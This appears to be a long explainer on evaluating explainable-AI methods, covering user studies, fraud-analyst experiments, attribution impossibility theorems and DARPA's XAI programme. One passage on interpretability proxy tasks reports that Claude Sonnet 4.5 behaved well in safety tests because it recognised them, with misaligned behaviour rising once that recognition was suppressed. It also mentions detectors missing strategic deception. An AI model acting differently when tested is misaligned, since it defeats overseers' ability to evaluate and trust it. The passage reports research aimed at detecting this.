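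Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the suggestion and its confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlighted words were added. Explanations written by one of the researchers did no better, so poor output from LIME can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

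The results also conflict with DARPA's second lesson. When the AI was wrong, explaining its suggested answer improved accuracy on the book reviews by 5% but reduced it on the beer reviews and the logic questions, because the explanations made people more inclined to agree with the AI. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the book reviews differed because most people could see the AI's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

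A reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* helps explain why performance on the reviews did not improve. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and a pilot without explanations could have revealed this beforehand. The reanalysis found more room for improvement in an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, which people judged poorly without help. LIME's heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8.

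But fake heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points. The confidence intervals for the real and fake heat maps overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Perhaps the highlighting made people read more carefully, or made them more willing to follow the AI. When a problem leaves people a lot of room to improve, even a worthless explanation can score well.

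### The average benefit across problems

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI's suggestions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people who had the suggestions alone by 0.09. The second difference was no longer statistically significant when Haag excluded the studies with a high risk of bias.

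The standard deviation on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews was 5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than half a percentage point. An evaluator would need more than 1,900 people in each group to detect it reliably.

This average could mean that explanations rarely help, or that most researchers test them on problems with little room for improvement. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because most studies did not report it or the available figures varied too little. Five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation beyond chance, and the average hardly changed without them. If many of the remaining problems had left a lot of room for improvement and explanations had produced it, the results should have varied more. The five unusual comparisons may be the most informative for an evaluator, who could look at what their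 tasks had in common.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. The improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI explained its answers and when the AI alone was better than the people. But the comparison group had no AI, so the first result does not isolate the effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call both findings exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

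### Showing users more of the system's mistakes

If a system is wrong in only 2% of cases, an evaluator can fill half the test with its mistakes. Doing so gives a much more precise estimate of how often users catch the mistakes, but it can also reverse the result. In the following invented example, explanations make users more suspicious of wrong labels and, to a lesser extent, correct ones. There are only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer.

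| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that users reject | 20% | 60% |
| Correct labels that users reject | 2% | 6% |
| Users' accuracy if half the labels are wrong | 59% | 77% |
| Users' accuracy if 2% of the labels are wrong | 96.4% | 93.3% |

In the test, explanations improve accuracy by 18 points. At work, they reduce it by about three points, because 49 of every 50 labels are correct and users with explanations reject more of these correct labels. With these figures, explanations improve accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 9% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, they could still be worth having if accepting a wrong label does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which may well be true for an intelligence analyst.

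The evaluator can report the two rejection rates separately and weight them by the system's real error rate. This corrects the calculation, but users who find that half the labels are wrong will probably learn to doubt them all, so the measured rates may not hold in the real job. Testing a smaller group at the real error rate would show how much users' behaviour changes.

Oversampling the model's errors does less harm when the user's task is to predict the model's output. Colin and colleagues chose wolf and fox photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, a precaution that Hase and Bansal had also taken. Their scores measure how well people understood the model but not how well people would decide when to trust it.

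Sometimes an evaluator can find a high error rate without making the test unrealistic. In Bansal and colleagues' two sets of reviews, the 25 cases on which the AI was least confident contained seven of its eight mistakes. If an organisation let the AI decide the other cases and sent only these 25 to people, those people would face an error rate of 28%. A test on these 25 cases would match their work, but it would leave out the eighth mistake, which the AI made with more confidence and no person would review.

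### Problems that get easier over time

The room shrinks as models improve. Suppose that a system starts a four-year programme at 90% accuracy and its error rate halves every year, while users accept whatever it suggests:

| Year | System's accuracy | Most that explanations can add | Judgements per group to detect a halving of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 points | 430 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 points | 900 |
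| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 1,840 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25 points | 3,730 |

If a team's explanations removed half the remaining errors every year, its measured gain would fall from 5 points in the first year to about 0.6 in the fourth, and its method would seem to be getting worse. By then, a test of the original size would probably be too small to detect the gain.

Bansal and colleagues chose their logic questions for a 2020 experiment because the AI and the participants were about equally accurate on them, at 65% and 67%. A stronger language model would make fewer mistakes on the same 20 questions, so its accuracy would no longer match people's.

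Some findings outlast the problems used to produce them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The 2026 analysis found the same pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely different set of studies. But this finding is about people and AI in general, and it doesn't help an evaluator rank this year's explanation methods on a problem from four years ago.

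Improvement may also change which mistakes remain. If developers fix the obvious ones first, users will miss a larger share of the rest, so explanations could help with a larger share. The number of user decisions that explanations can correct would then fall more slowly, but it can't exceed the number of mistakes plus the number of correct answers that users reject.

An evaluator could stop the ageing by keeping the original model for all four years. Scores would stay comparable, but by the end the teams would be explaining a system nobody would deploy.

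The alternative is to make the problem harder, as DARPA planned to do during its programme. The user must still be able to notice when the software fails. Blurring the truck footage, for example, would make the software fail more often but could destroy the evidence an analyst needs to notice the failure. Footage from a new kind of site might be better, if an expert with plenty of time can still work out what is happening.

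An evaluator can fix the user, the decision and the score at the start of a four-year programme, but should expect to replace the cases. Before each round, a pilot group would work with the current system's answers but no explanations. If the group made very few mistakes, the evaluator would move to a harder source of cases, such as night footage, rather than pick out individual clips that people got wrong, which would be oversampling. The evaluator would also need to run at least one of the previous year's methods on the new cases to compare one year with the next.

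## When a problem tailored to its use is better

Even if an evaluator chooses the decision, score and difficulty of a shared problem well, the results may be of little use to a particular organisation. Its staff may see a different mix of cases, have options that the test left out, or lose far more from one kind of mistake than from another. The weakest premise in the argument for general problems is that results carry over to real uses.

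### Tailoring to a method and tailoring to a use

DARPA's rule against tailored problems did not distinguish between tailoring a problem to a project's method and tailoring it to the project's intended use.

Suppose the heat map team in the flagged-clips example tests its method on clips in which a single truck fills most of the frame. Heat maps look good on such clips because each clip has one large object to highlight. The team has tailored the problem to its method, so readers can't tell from a high score how well heat maps would work on an analyst's ordinary clips.

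Now suppose a customs office wants help with its own queue. Its officers have two minutes to review each clip of night footage from two ports, and they can pass doubtful clips to a supervisor. This problem is just as narrow, but its details come from the officers' work. Teams that use rule lists or past examples as explanations can attempt it too, and if heat maps do badly on night footage, the office needs to know.

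An evaluator can check whether a team has tailored a problem to its method by imagining that the team used a different method. If switching from heat maps to rules would be a reason to choose other clips, the team has fitted the problem to its method. The customs office would keep the same clips whichever method it tried. DARPA's rule is a sensible guard against problems chosen to make a method look good, but applied to the customs office, it would exclude the evidence the office wants.

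### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Example | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded: experts do the real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients | Tests the explanation's actual purpose | Experts are scarce and expensive |
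| Human-grounded: lay people do a simplified task | People predict a model's output | Cheaper, with many more participants | The simpler task may leave out what matters at work |
| Functionally grounded: a formula scores the explanation | Count the rules in a list | Needs no participants | The formula may not measure anything that helps a person |

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" recommends matching the test to the claim. A researcher who claims to help doctors should test the method with doctors, or at least on a closely related task. Formulas that score explanations are suitable once experiments with people have shown that they measure something useful. They can also be used while a method is immature, or when an experiment with people would be unethical.

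Much of the evidence on explanation methods comes from the middle level. The data scientists who judged FICO's contest and the participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment had to predict a model's output, which few people do at work. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which how well people predicted the output with the help of explanations did not indicate how much the explanations helped them with a real task.

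A test with real experts can still be uninformative. Amarasinghe's team describes a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthetists looked at recorded operations and tried to predict dangerously low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with neither. Nobody saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to find out which simple tests can stand in for more demanding ones. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method served the task. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Researchers could then use matrix factorisation, a technique that online shops use to recommend products, to look for a few hidden factors behind the pattern and predict which methods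 would suit a new task.

The kind of explanation people need may depend on how much time they have, how expert they are, and whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model. A nurse who checks for an error at the bedside and a moderator who reviews a social media post might need similar explanations, because both have to judge a single case quickly. Researchers could test whether these factors matter with inexpensive simulated tasks that change one factor at a time.

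The table would take a lot of work to fill in, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application, and it would need many columns, one for each method. If an evaluator tries six methods on both a quick test and a real task, the two sets of results must have a correlation above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten methods the threshold is 0.63, and measurement error in each cell makes a high correlation harder to find. But each row compares several methods on one real task, so filling in the table would itself require shared problems.

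### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments on fraud detection show how much the details of a use can matter. A large online retailer uses a model to score each order's risk of fraud. The retailer automatically approves orders with low scores and refuses those with high scores. Analysts review most of the orders in between, where the model is least certain.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts 1,300 of these orders, chosen so that half were fraudulent. For 200 orders, the analysts saw only the purchase details. For another 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they also saw both the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, and TreeInterpreter does something similar for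 models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk score and in green if they lowered it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model, methods and analysts, but tried to match the analysts' job more closely. They used the true rate of fraud among reviewed orders, 15%. Analysts could now escalate an order to a senior colleague as well as approve or refuse it. Each condition had 500 orders. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's time stamp.

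They also changed the main score from accuracy to the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

revenue lost = (0.8 · B + 3 · M) / (4 · L)

B is the value of legitimate orders that the analysts blocked, M is the value of fraudulent orders they missed, and L is the value of all legitimate orders. The weights are estimates based on sales data and conversations with the analysts. Blocking a legitimate order costs less than its value because the customer may pay with another card. Missing a fraudulent order costs the retailer the goods and a surcharge, and may attract more fraud. The denominator includes a 4 because a customer whose order goes through is expected to spend another three times its value later.

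Accuracy is a poor measure of performance at the true fraud rate. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the revenue, more than the real analysts lost in any condition.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Time | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Time | Revenue lost |
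|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

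In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations produced no significant change in accuracy or revenue and slowed the analysts down. Analysts who used LIME had the highest accuracy of all seven conditions but also lost the most revenue, because they blocked fewer orders of both kinds. Neither result differed significantly from that of the score alone, but an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have picked the method that did worst on revenue.

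The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they had the score, and 36% when they also had LIME explanations. They rated the fake explanations much lower than the real ones, but their decisions were about as good with either.

The higher share of fraud in the first experiment can't explain the different results by arithmetic alone. With the second experiment's rates of caught fraud and blocked orders, accuracy on a half-fraudulent sample would have been about 65% with the details, 69% with the score, and 64% or 65% with each of the real explanation methods. In the first experiment, accuracy fell when analysts got the score and then rose with explanations, so they must have decided differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected less fraud did badly when half the orders were fraudulent, but that doesn't explain why the score would make them worse.

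Chance may also have played a part, since the drop in accuracy with the score had a p-value of 0.08. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the later improvement with explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. In both experiments the analysts got the details first, then the score, then the explanations, so the effects of practice and tiredness can't be separated from those of the information. The second experiment had only about 75 frauds among the 500 orders in each condition, so even the fall in the share of frauds caught, from 49% with the score to about 40% with explanations, could be due to chance.

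The two experiments therefore can't show which design change mattered, but they do show that naming a use is not enough to define a test problem. An evaluator who announced "fraud review" as a common problem would still have to choose a fraud rate, a set of options and a cost for each kind of mistake. Those choices could determine which method wins, and they may be wrong for another retailer.

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods for specific uses. Their results are a reason to try, but they didn't test such a method, so it might have failed too. The analysts wanted a method to show how the highlighted features related to their team's past decisions, and suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that they could find the relevant details faster.

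### Why one attribution can't answer every question

There are also mathematical reasons to begin with the use. Suppose a model scores each loan applicant with the formula f(x) = 6x − x², where x is the applicant's number of credit accounts. An applicant with four accounts scores 8.

Two numbers can both describe a model correctly but be answers to different questions. Suppose a loan officer asks why an applicant with four accounts scores higher than someone with none. Her accounts add f(4) − f(0) = 8 points. The applicant instead asks how to raise her score. The slope of the curve at x = 4 is −2, so she should close an account, which would raise her score to 9. If she took the officer's answer as advice and opened a fifth account, her score would fall to 5.

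Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight attribution methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and the plain gradient, all fit a simple function g to the model f around a chosen case. The methods differ in which altered versions of the case they use and how they measure g's error.

Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function as simple as g can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. In the loan example, the curve starts at 0, rises to 9 and returns to 0 between zero and six accounts, so every straight line is off by at least 4.5 points somewhere in that range. A line that fits well around x = 4 must therefore be off by that much somewhere else.

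The theorem imposes no constraint when the model is as simple as the explanation, since d is then zero. The bad neighbourhood also may not matter to any user. If every user asked about small changes, one method could be best for all of them.

But the choice of neighbourhood did matter in an experiment by Han and colleagues on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. They checked how well each method identified features that hardly affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME and SHAP were among the best methods. When they added random noise to the features instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. They found the same pattern on FICO's loan data. Choosing one of these checks as the common score would therefore largely determine which methods rank highest.

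*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reaches a stronger conclusion about SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. Both methods are complete, meaning all the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline cases. Both are also linear, meaning a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the same score as it would alone.

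With one feature and a baseline of no accounts, a complete method has to give the applicant's accounts a score of f(4) − f(0). Two very different models can then get the same score:

| Model | No accounts | Three | Four | Five | Attribution at four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x − x² | 0 | 9 | 8 | 5 | +8 |
| 2x | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | +8 |

Opening an account lowers the applicant's score under one model and raises it under the other. Someone who sees only "+8" can't tell which model it came from.

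The theorem extends this to any two patterns of behaviour near a case. It assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about, and that the model could be any function in a rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size. One can then keep the function fixed near the case and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any value. If a user relies only on the attribution, the guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two patterns add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

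This guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so a user who knows more about the model can do better. If a rule like FICO's guaranteed that the score never fell as accounts increased, the applicant could rule out 6x − x². *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies such assumptions. If the model could be any polynomial, its value and slope at one point reveal nothing about how it classifies other points, but they are informative if the slope is bounded and changes smoothly.

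Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image result may understate how useful heat maps are, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people look at whole regions.

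Once the question is clear, the user can often just query the model. The applicant could try three accounts and then five. To find out whether a model is sensitive to one feature, the user can vary it at random n times. The chance of detecting a sensitive model is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L · δ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the user varies the feature, and L is how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. Checking ten features together at the same settings takes roughly 20,000 queries, so this works better for a few named features than for all the pixels in a photograph.

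When two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and credit limit, equally accurate models may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. An evaluator who wants explanations to stay the same after retraining may have to choose a different method from one who wants them to match the current model exactly.

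These theorems rule out a universal best method only among certain attributions, not among all forms of explanation. A counterfactual, such as "with three accounts you would have scored 9", answers the applicant's question directly. Someone who can read the formula 6x − x² can answer both her question and the officer's. The theorems also leave open whether rules or past examples could serve many uses well.

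### Proxy tasks for language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models have been debating a similar question since late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks goals that could help make artificial general intelligence safe and measures progress with proxy tasks on current models. Nanda (2025) made the same case for his team's change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

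One of the post's examples comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, but this was because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The long-term goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and Sonnet 4.5 served as a proxy for them.

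The team also regrets how it judged its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It mostly measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and found it hard to say what a better score meant. Practical tasks were more informative. The team's prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false, but autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. A single overall score would have hidden this difference.

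*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind makes the same point with the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its output openly states that it is about to lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends continually looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal, and replacing the task when it does.

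*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who score themselves on both understanding and control will end up pursuing only control, because it is easier to measure. The Sonnet example partly supports this, since the researchers changed the model's behaviour with a very incomplete understanding of it. But a proxy task can require understanding, for example if an investigator has to find a hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues' teams did, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving the user.

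One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a good reason to fund some research without a use in mind, but a weaker reason not to test the results. The paper also allows a period of open exploration before a researcher has to find a proxy task.

The harder problem is that nobody can check these proxies against their real use, because the future models that DeepMind's team cares about don't exist yet. A retailer, by contrast, can compare a test with what its analysts do the following month. DeepMind's researchers can at least test each method on several quite different proxies, as AuditBench does with its easier and harder models.

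### Sharing a use

Several teams can share a problem tailored to one use, as long as their methods help with the same decision. In the fraud review, for example, the same analysts used three explanation methods and two kinds of fake explanation. They had the same three options throughout, and the researchers scored all the methods and fakes by revenue and time. A team with a rule list or an archive of similar past orders could have tested its method in the same way.

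Other retailers with different costs can also use the results. With LIME, analysts blocked 8% of legitimate orders and caught 38.7% of frauds. With the score alone, they blocked 12% and caught 49.3%. If all orders had the same value, the score alone would be better for this retailer, which lost an estimated 10% of the customers it wrongly refused, and LIME would be better for a retailer that lost more than about 30%. These differences are too uncertain to act on, but the same calculation would work with a larger trial. As with a changed error rate, the evaluator has to report the two rates separately, and a retailer with very different costs would still need a small trial of its own.

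A shared problem doesn't work when users face different decisions, even if they have the same data and model. The loan officer has to justify a score by comparison with other applicants, while the applicant has to decide what to change. If the evaluator scores every method on the applicant's decision, a method that correctly reports +8 will score poorly because it misleads her. A method that reports the slope will score poorly if the evaluator uses the officer's justification instead.

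Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests that results from a neutral task, such as asking both people to predict the model's output, would be a poor guide to either decision. Neither person has to make such predictions in real life.

A general scale of quality doesn't solve this either. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), which grew out of work in DARPA's programme, ranks explanations on seven levels by how deeply they help a user make sense of a system. A heat map is at level 1, decision rules are at level 4, and tools that let users explore changed cases are at level 6. By design, the scale doesn't account for who the user is or what form the explanation takes. Developers can use it to think about what their explanations lack, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation improves anyone's decisions. The applicant would probably benefit from exploring changed cases, but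 a fraud analyst with about a minute for each order might only lose time.

For the loan model, the evaluator needs two test problems that use the same data but are scored separately, one for the officer's decision and one for the applicant's.

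## How an evaluator sets common tests for many teams

DARPA planned to give its eleven teams common problems but later dropped the plan. Two other programmes, Project Halo and TrojAI, kept their common tests to the end. Common tests were easier to set in those programmes because all the teams in each one produced the same kind of output.

### DARPA's plan in 2016

In DARPA's call, Gunning divided the programme's four years into two phases. For the first 18 months, the teams would work on their own problems while the evaluator drew up common ones with their help. For the remaining 30 months, the teams would work on the common problems. Each team would have one formal evaluation on its own problem, in months 14 to 16, and two on the common problems, a year apart.

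DARPA told bidders that they would set the rules and run the tests themselves in the first phase, and that the evaluator would do most of this in the second. The evaluator would then also supply the test data, recruit the participants and analyse the results. The call sets out seven steps for testing a team on a common problem:

1. The evaluator presents a subject area, with training data or a simulator, and describes tasks that the final user test might include.
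2. The team trains an explainable model for those tasks, and the evaluator may estimate how many hours of work this takes.
3. The team connects the model to its explanation interface.
4. Users carry out tasks while the system makes decisions and explains them.
5. The decisions and explanations help the users or get in their way.
6. The evaluator measures the model's performance and the effectiveness of the explanations.
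7. The evaluator also tests existing machine learning techniques with a basic interface, to get a baseline.

Gunning wanted the problems to vary, partly to prevent over-engineering, or building a system around the details of one problem. A team that expects the same 20 truck clips every year can write a good explanation for each clip by hand. If the next round shows ships at a dock, those explanations are useless, but a method that derives its explanations from the model may still work. Changing the problems also let the evaluator make them harder as the systems improved.

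Counting the hours of work guards against another kind of tailoring. Two teams might get the same score, one by training a model overnight and the other by having six engineers write rules for a month. A later developer with a new problem would want to know how much work each method took.

Without a baseline, the evaluator might learn which of the eleven new systems did best, but not whether any of them served users better than ordinary software would have. Teams working on a common problem can all be compared with the same baseline. If they work on separate problems, each team needs its own, and a team that builds its own baseline has little reason to build a good one.

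The contract required the teams to deliver their software to DARPA, but they didn't have to hand it over for the evaluations. Each team would run its system on its own computers, give users access through a web page, and provide a connection through which the evaluator could send data. Research software is often hard to install elsewhere, and this way the evaluator wouldn't have to get eleven prototypes working. But the test cases would be harder to keep secret, because a team could record them as they passed through its machines. The evaluator would therefore need new cases for every round.

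### What the teams chose

The table in Gunning and Aha lists the test problems that the teams chose for themselves. Some entries were still plans in 2019.

| Team | Autonomy | Data analytics |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Driving, StarCraft II | Visual question answering, filtering tasks |
| Charles River Analytics | Atari games, StarCraft II | Pedestrian detection, activity recognition |
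| University of California, Los Angeles | Household robots in virtual reality, driving | Events seen by a network of cameras |
| Oregon State University | Its own strategy game, StarCraft II | – |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Simulated drone flights | – |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Standard simulated tasks, the electrical grid, service robots, educational software | – |
| SRI International | – | Visual question answering, questions about films |
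| Raytheon BBN | – | Visual question answering |
| University of Texas at Dallas | – | Activities in cooking videos and a biology laboratory |
| Texas A&M University | – | Posts, news sites and images |
| Rutgers University | – | Images, text, visual question answering, film events |

Two problems attracted several teams without instruction from the evaluator. Three of the six autonomy teams listed StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players build armies and fight for territory. Four of the eight analytics teams listed visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture. Only the Palo Alto team listed ArduPilot, the drone simulator that DARPA had used as its example.

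The four teams working on visual question answering planned very different explanations, which modestly supports the idea that some problems can be approached with several methods. SRI combined written justifications with pictures of the evidence, Raytheon BBN presented an argument that also ruled out alternative answers, and Rutgers showed training examples. But the teams hadn't agreed on a test problem in DARPA's full sense, because they used various datasets and nobody had set a common decision for users to make.

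### Four conditions for every study

In the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator, standardised only the template it gave the teams for their experiments. The template had four conditions, and the Florida psychologists helped with it. The scores below are invented.

| Condition | What the user works with | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself | 74% |
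| Without explanation | The team's system with its explanations switched off | 70% |
| Partial explanation | The team's system with some features of the explanations removed | 75% |
| With explanation | The team's complete system | 76% |

In this example, explanations raise users' accuracy by 6 percentage points, from 70% to 76%. But the team had to replace an ordinary model with a less accurate one that it could explain, which lowered users' accuracy by 4 points. An organisation that switched from the ordinary system to the team's would gain only 2 points. A team that reported only its own system's results with and without explanations would overstate the benefit of switching.

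The partial condition shows which features of an explanation matter. Here the reduced version produces 5 of the 6 points, so the team might drop the remaining features to give users less to read. All of these comparisons use a single problem, so a team can find out whether its own explanations help without any other team attempting that problem.

### The change of plan

In the 2016 schedule, the second phase was titled "Comparative Evaluations". By 2019, Gunning and Aha were calling it "Government Evaluations" and wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the challenge problems. DARPA may already have been moving away from a direct comparison, but the new wording also fits the old plan.

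Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) explain in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, that DARPA decided against having the teams work on common problems because it came to think that exploring many approaches across many domains was more valuable. In the final year, the Naval Research Laboratory instead scored the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. Roughly 12,700 people took part in the teams' studies over the programme.

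An evaluator could use this scoring system to compare studies. Suppose one team tests its explanations on 300 people, includes a control group, and finds no benefit. Another tests 15 people without a control group and reports a gain of 20 points. The evaluator should give the first team's study a much higher score, because its result is more likely to be true.

The score doesn't measure how well the explanations work. The team with the better study showed that its method didn't help, and the other team's method might be excellent. Even if every team ran a flawless study, the evaluator couldn't rank the methods, because the eleven reliable results would come from different problems.

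Scoring the studies was still worthwhile. Much of the research on explanations has no control group or no users at all, and a programme that pushes its teams to run sound experiments produces evidence that others can use. Scoring studies also suits a field with immature methods, because a ranking of eleven prototypes on two problems might be out of date within a year or two.

The retrospective reports no test of the abandoned plan. An evaluator could have tried it on a small scale, such as by giving the three StarCraft II teams the same game situations and user decision. Without such a trial, the claim that breadth was more valuable rests on the judgement of people who had managed or evaluated the programme. They knew its teams and their difficulties better than outsiders did, but they were also judging their own decision.

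### What a round of common tests would have cost

Three of the eleven teams worked in both areas and eight in only one, so with one common problem in each area there would have been 3 × 2 + 8 = 14 pairs of a team and a problem. If each pair needed all four conditions, with 50 people in each, one round would have taken

14 × 4 × 50 = 2,800 people

The figure of 50 people per condition is an assumption, and it would allow only a coarse comparison. If each person made 20 decisions and got about 70% of them right, groups of 50 would have at best an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points. Detecting a three-point difference would take 180 people per condition, which would raise the total to roughly 10,000 people per round.

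Common problems also require somewhat fewer participants. All the teams in an area could share one control group, because the control system would be the same for all of them. The evaluation would then need 14 × 3 + 2 = 44 groups, or 2,200 people, instead of 56 groups.

DARPA could probably have found the 5,600 people needed for two rounds of 2,800, since the teams' own studies recruited more than twice that number. Adapting each method to a new problem looks like a bigger obstacle. Oregon State's programmers write part of a game-playing agent by hand and mark the points where it has to learn what to do. They also label the types of reward in the game, and experts attach descriptions to the features the system learns. The team would have to do most of this again for a new game. The Palo Alto team's interface drew a drone's route on a map and divided it into segments that it could explain,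 which would be of little use for a battle in StarCraft II.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. In his presentation to bidders, Gunning expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. If the evaluator had chosen StarCraft II and visual question answering as the common problems, seven of the 14 pairs would already have been in place, and the other seven would each have required a team to move to a new problem. At three months per move, those seven moves would have cost between $1.4 million and $3.5 million. Paying the 2,800 participants $20 each would have cost $56,000.

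Judging from these figures, adaptation was the likelier obstacle, though DARPA's stated reason was the value of breadth. Finding participants may have been harder in some cases, because DARPA wanted people with average expertise in the subject. Far fewer people can judge a drone mission than can answer questions about a photograph, and the total of 12,700 participants doesn't show how many had such expertise.

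### Project Halo's chemistry exam

Project Halo tested systems that reason from knowledge, such as the laws of chemistry, that people have written in a formal language. *Project Halo Update* recounts that the project's sponsor, Vulcan Inc., asked AI experts to represent 70 pages of the syllabus for advanced placement chemistry, a college-level course for American high school students. Their systems then had to answer questions on it. Three teams, led by SRI International, Cycorp and Ontoprise, took part in this pilot, which Vulcan reported in 2004.

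Vulcan gave the three teams 50 sample questions and four months to build their systems. It then locked the systems on its own identical servers before releasing an exam of 100 new questions. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their systems' formal languages, but they could no longer change the systems.

Withholding the questions until the systems were locked limits overfitting, in which a system is fitted to the examples used to build it and does worse on new ones. Ontoprise's system could handle about 30% of the sample questions at first and about 70% after the team refined it. That improvement might mean that the system now contained more chemistry or that the team had patched it for those particular questions, and the only way to tell is to test it on questions nobody has seen.

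SRI seemed especially likely to overfit, because it started from the sample questions and worked backwards to the knowledge needed to answer them. Cycorp started from the textbook to avoid fitting its knowledge too closely to the samples. On the exam, SRI gave slightly more correct answers than Ontoprise, and Ontoprise slightly more than Cycorp. Working from the samples evidently did not hurt SRI's system on new questions, perhaps because the team had also looked for more questions in past exams.

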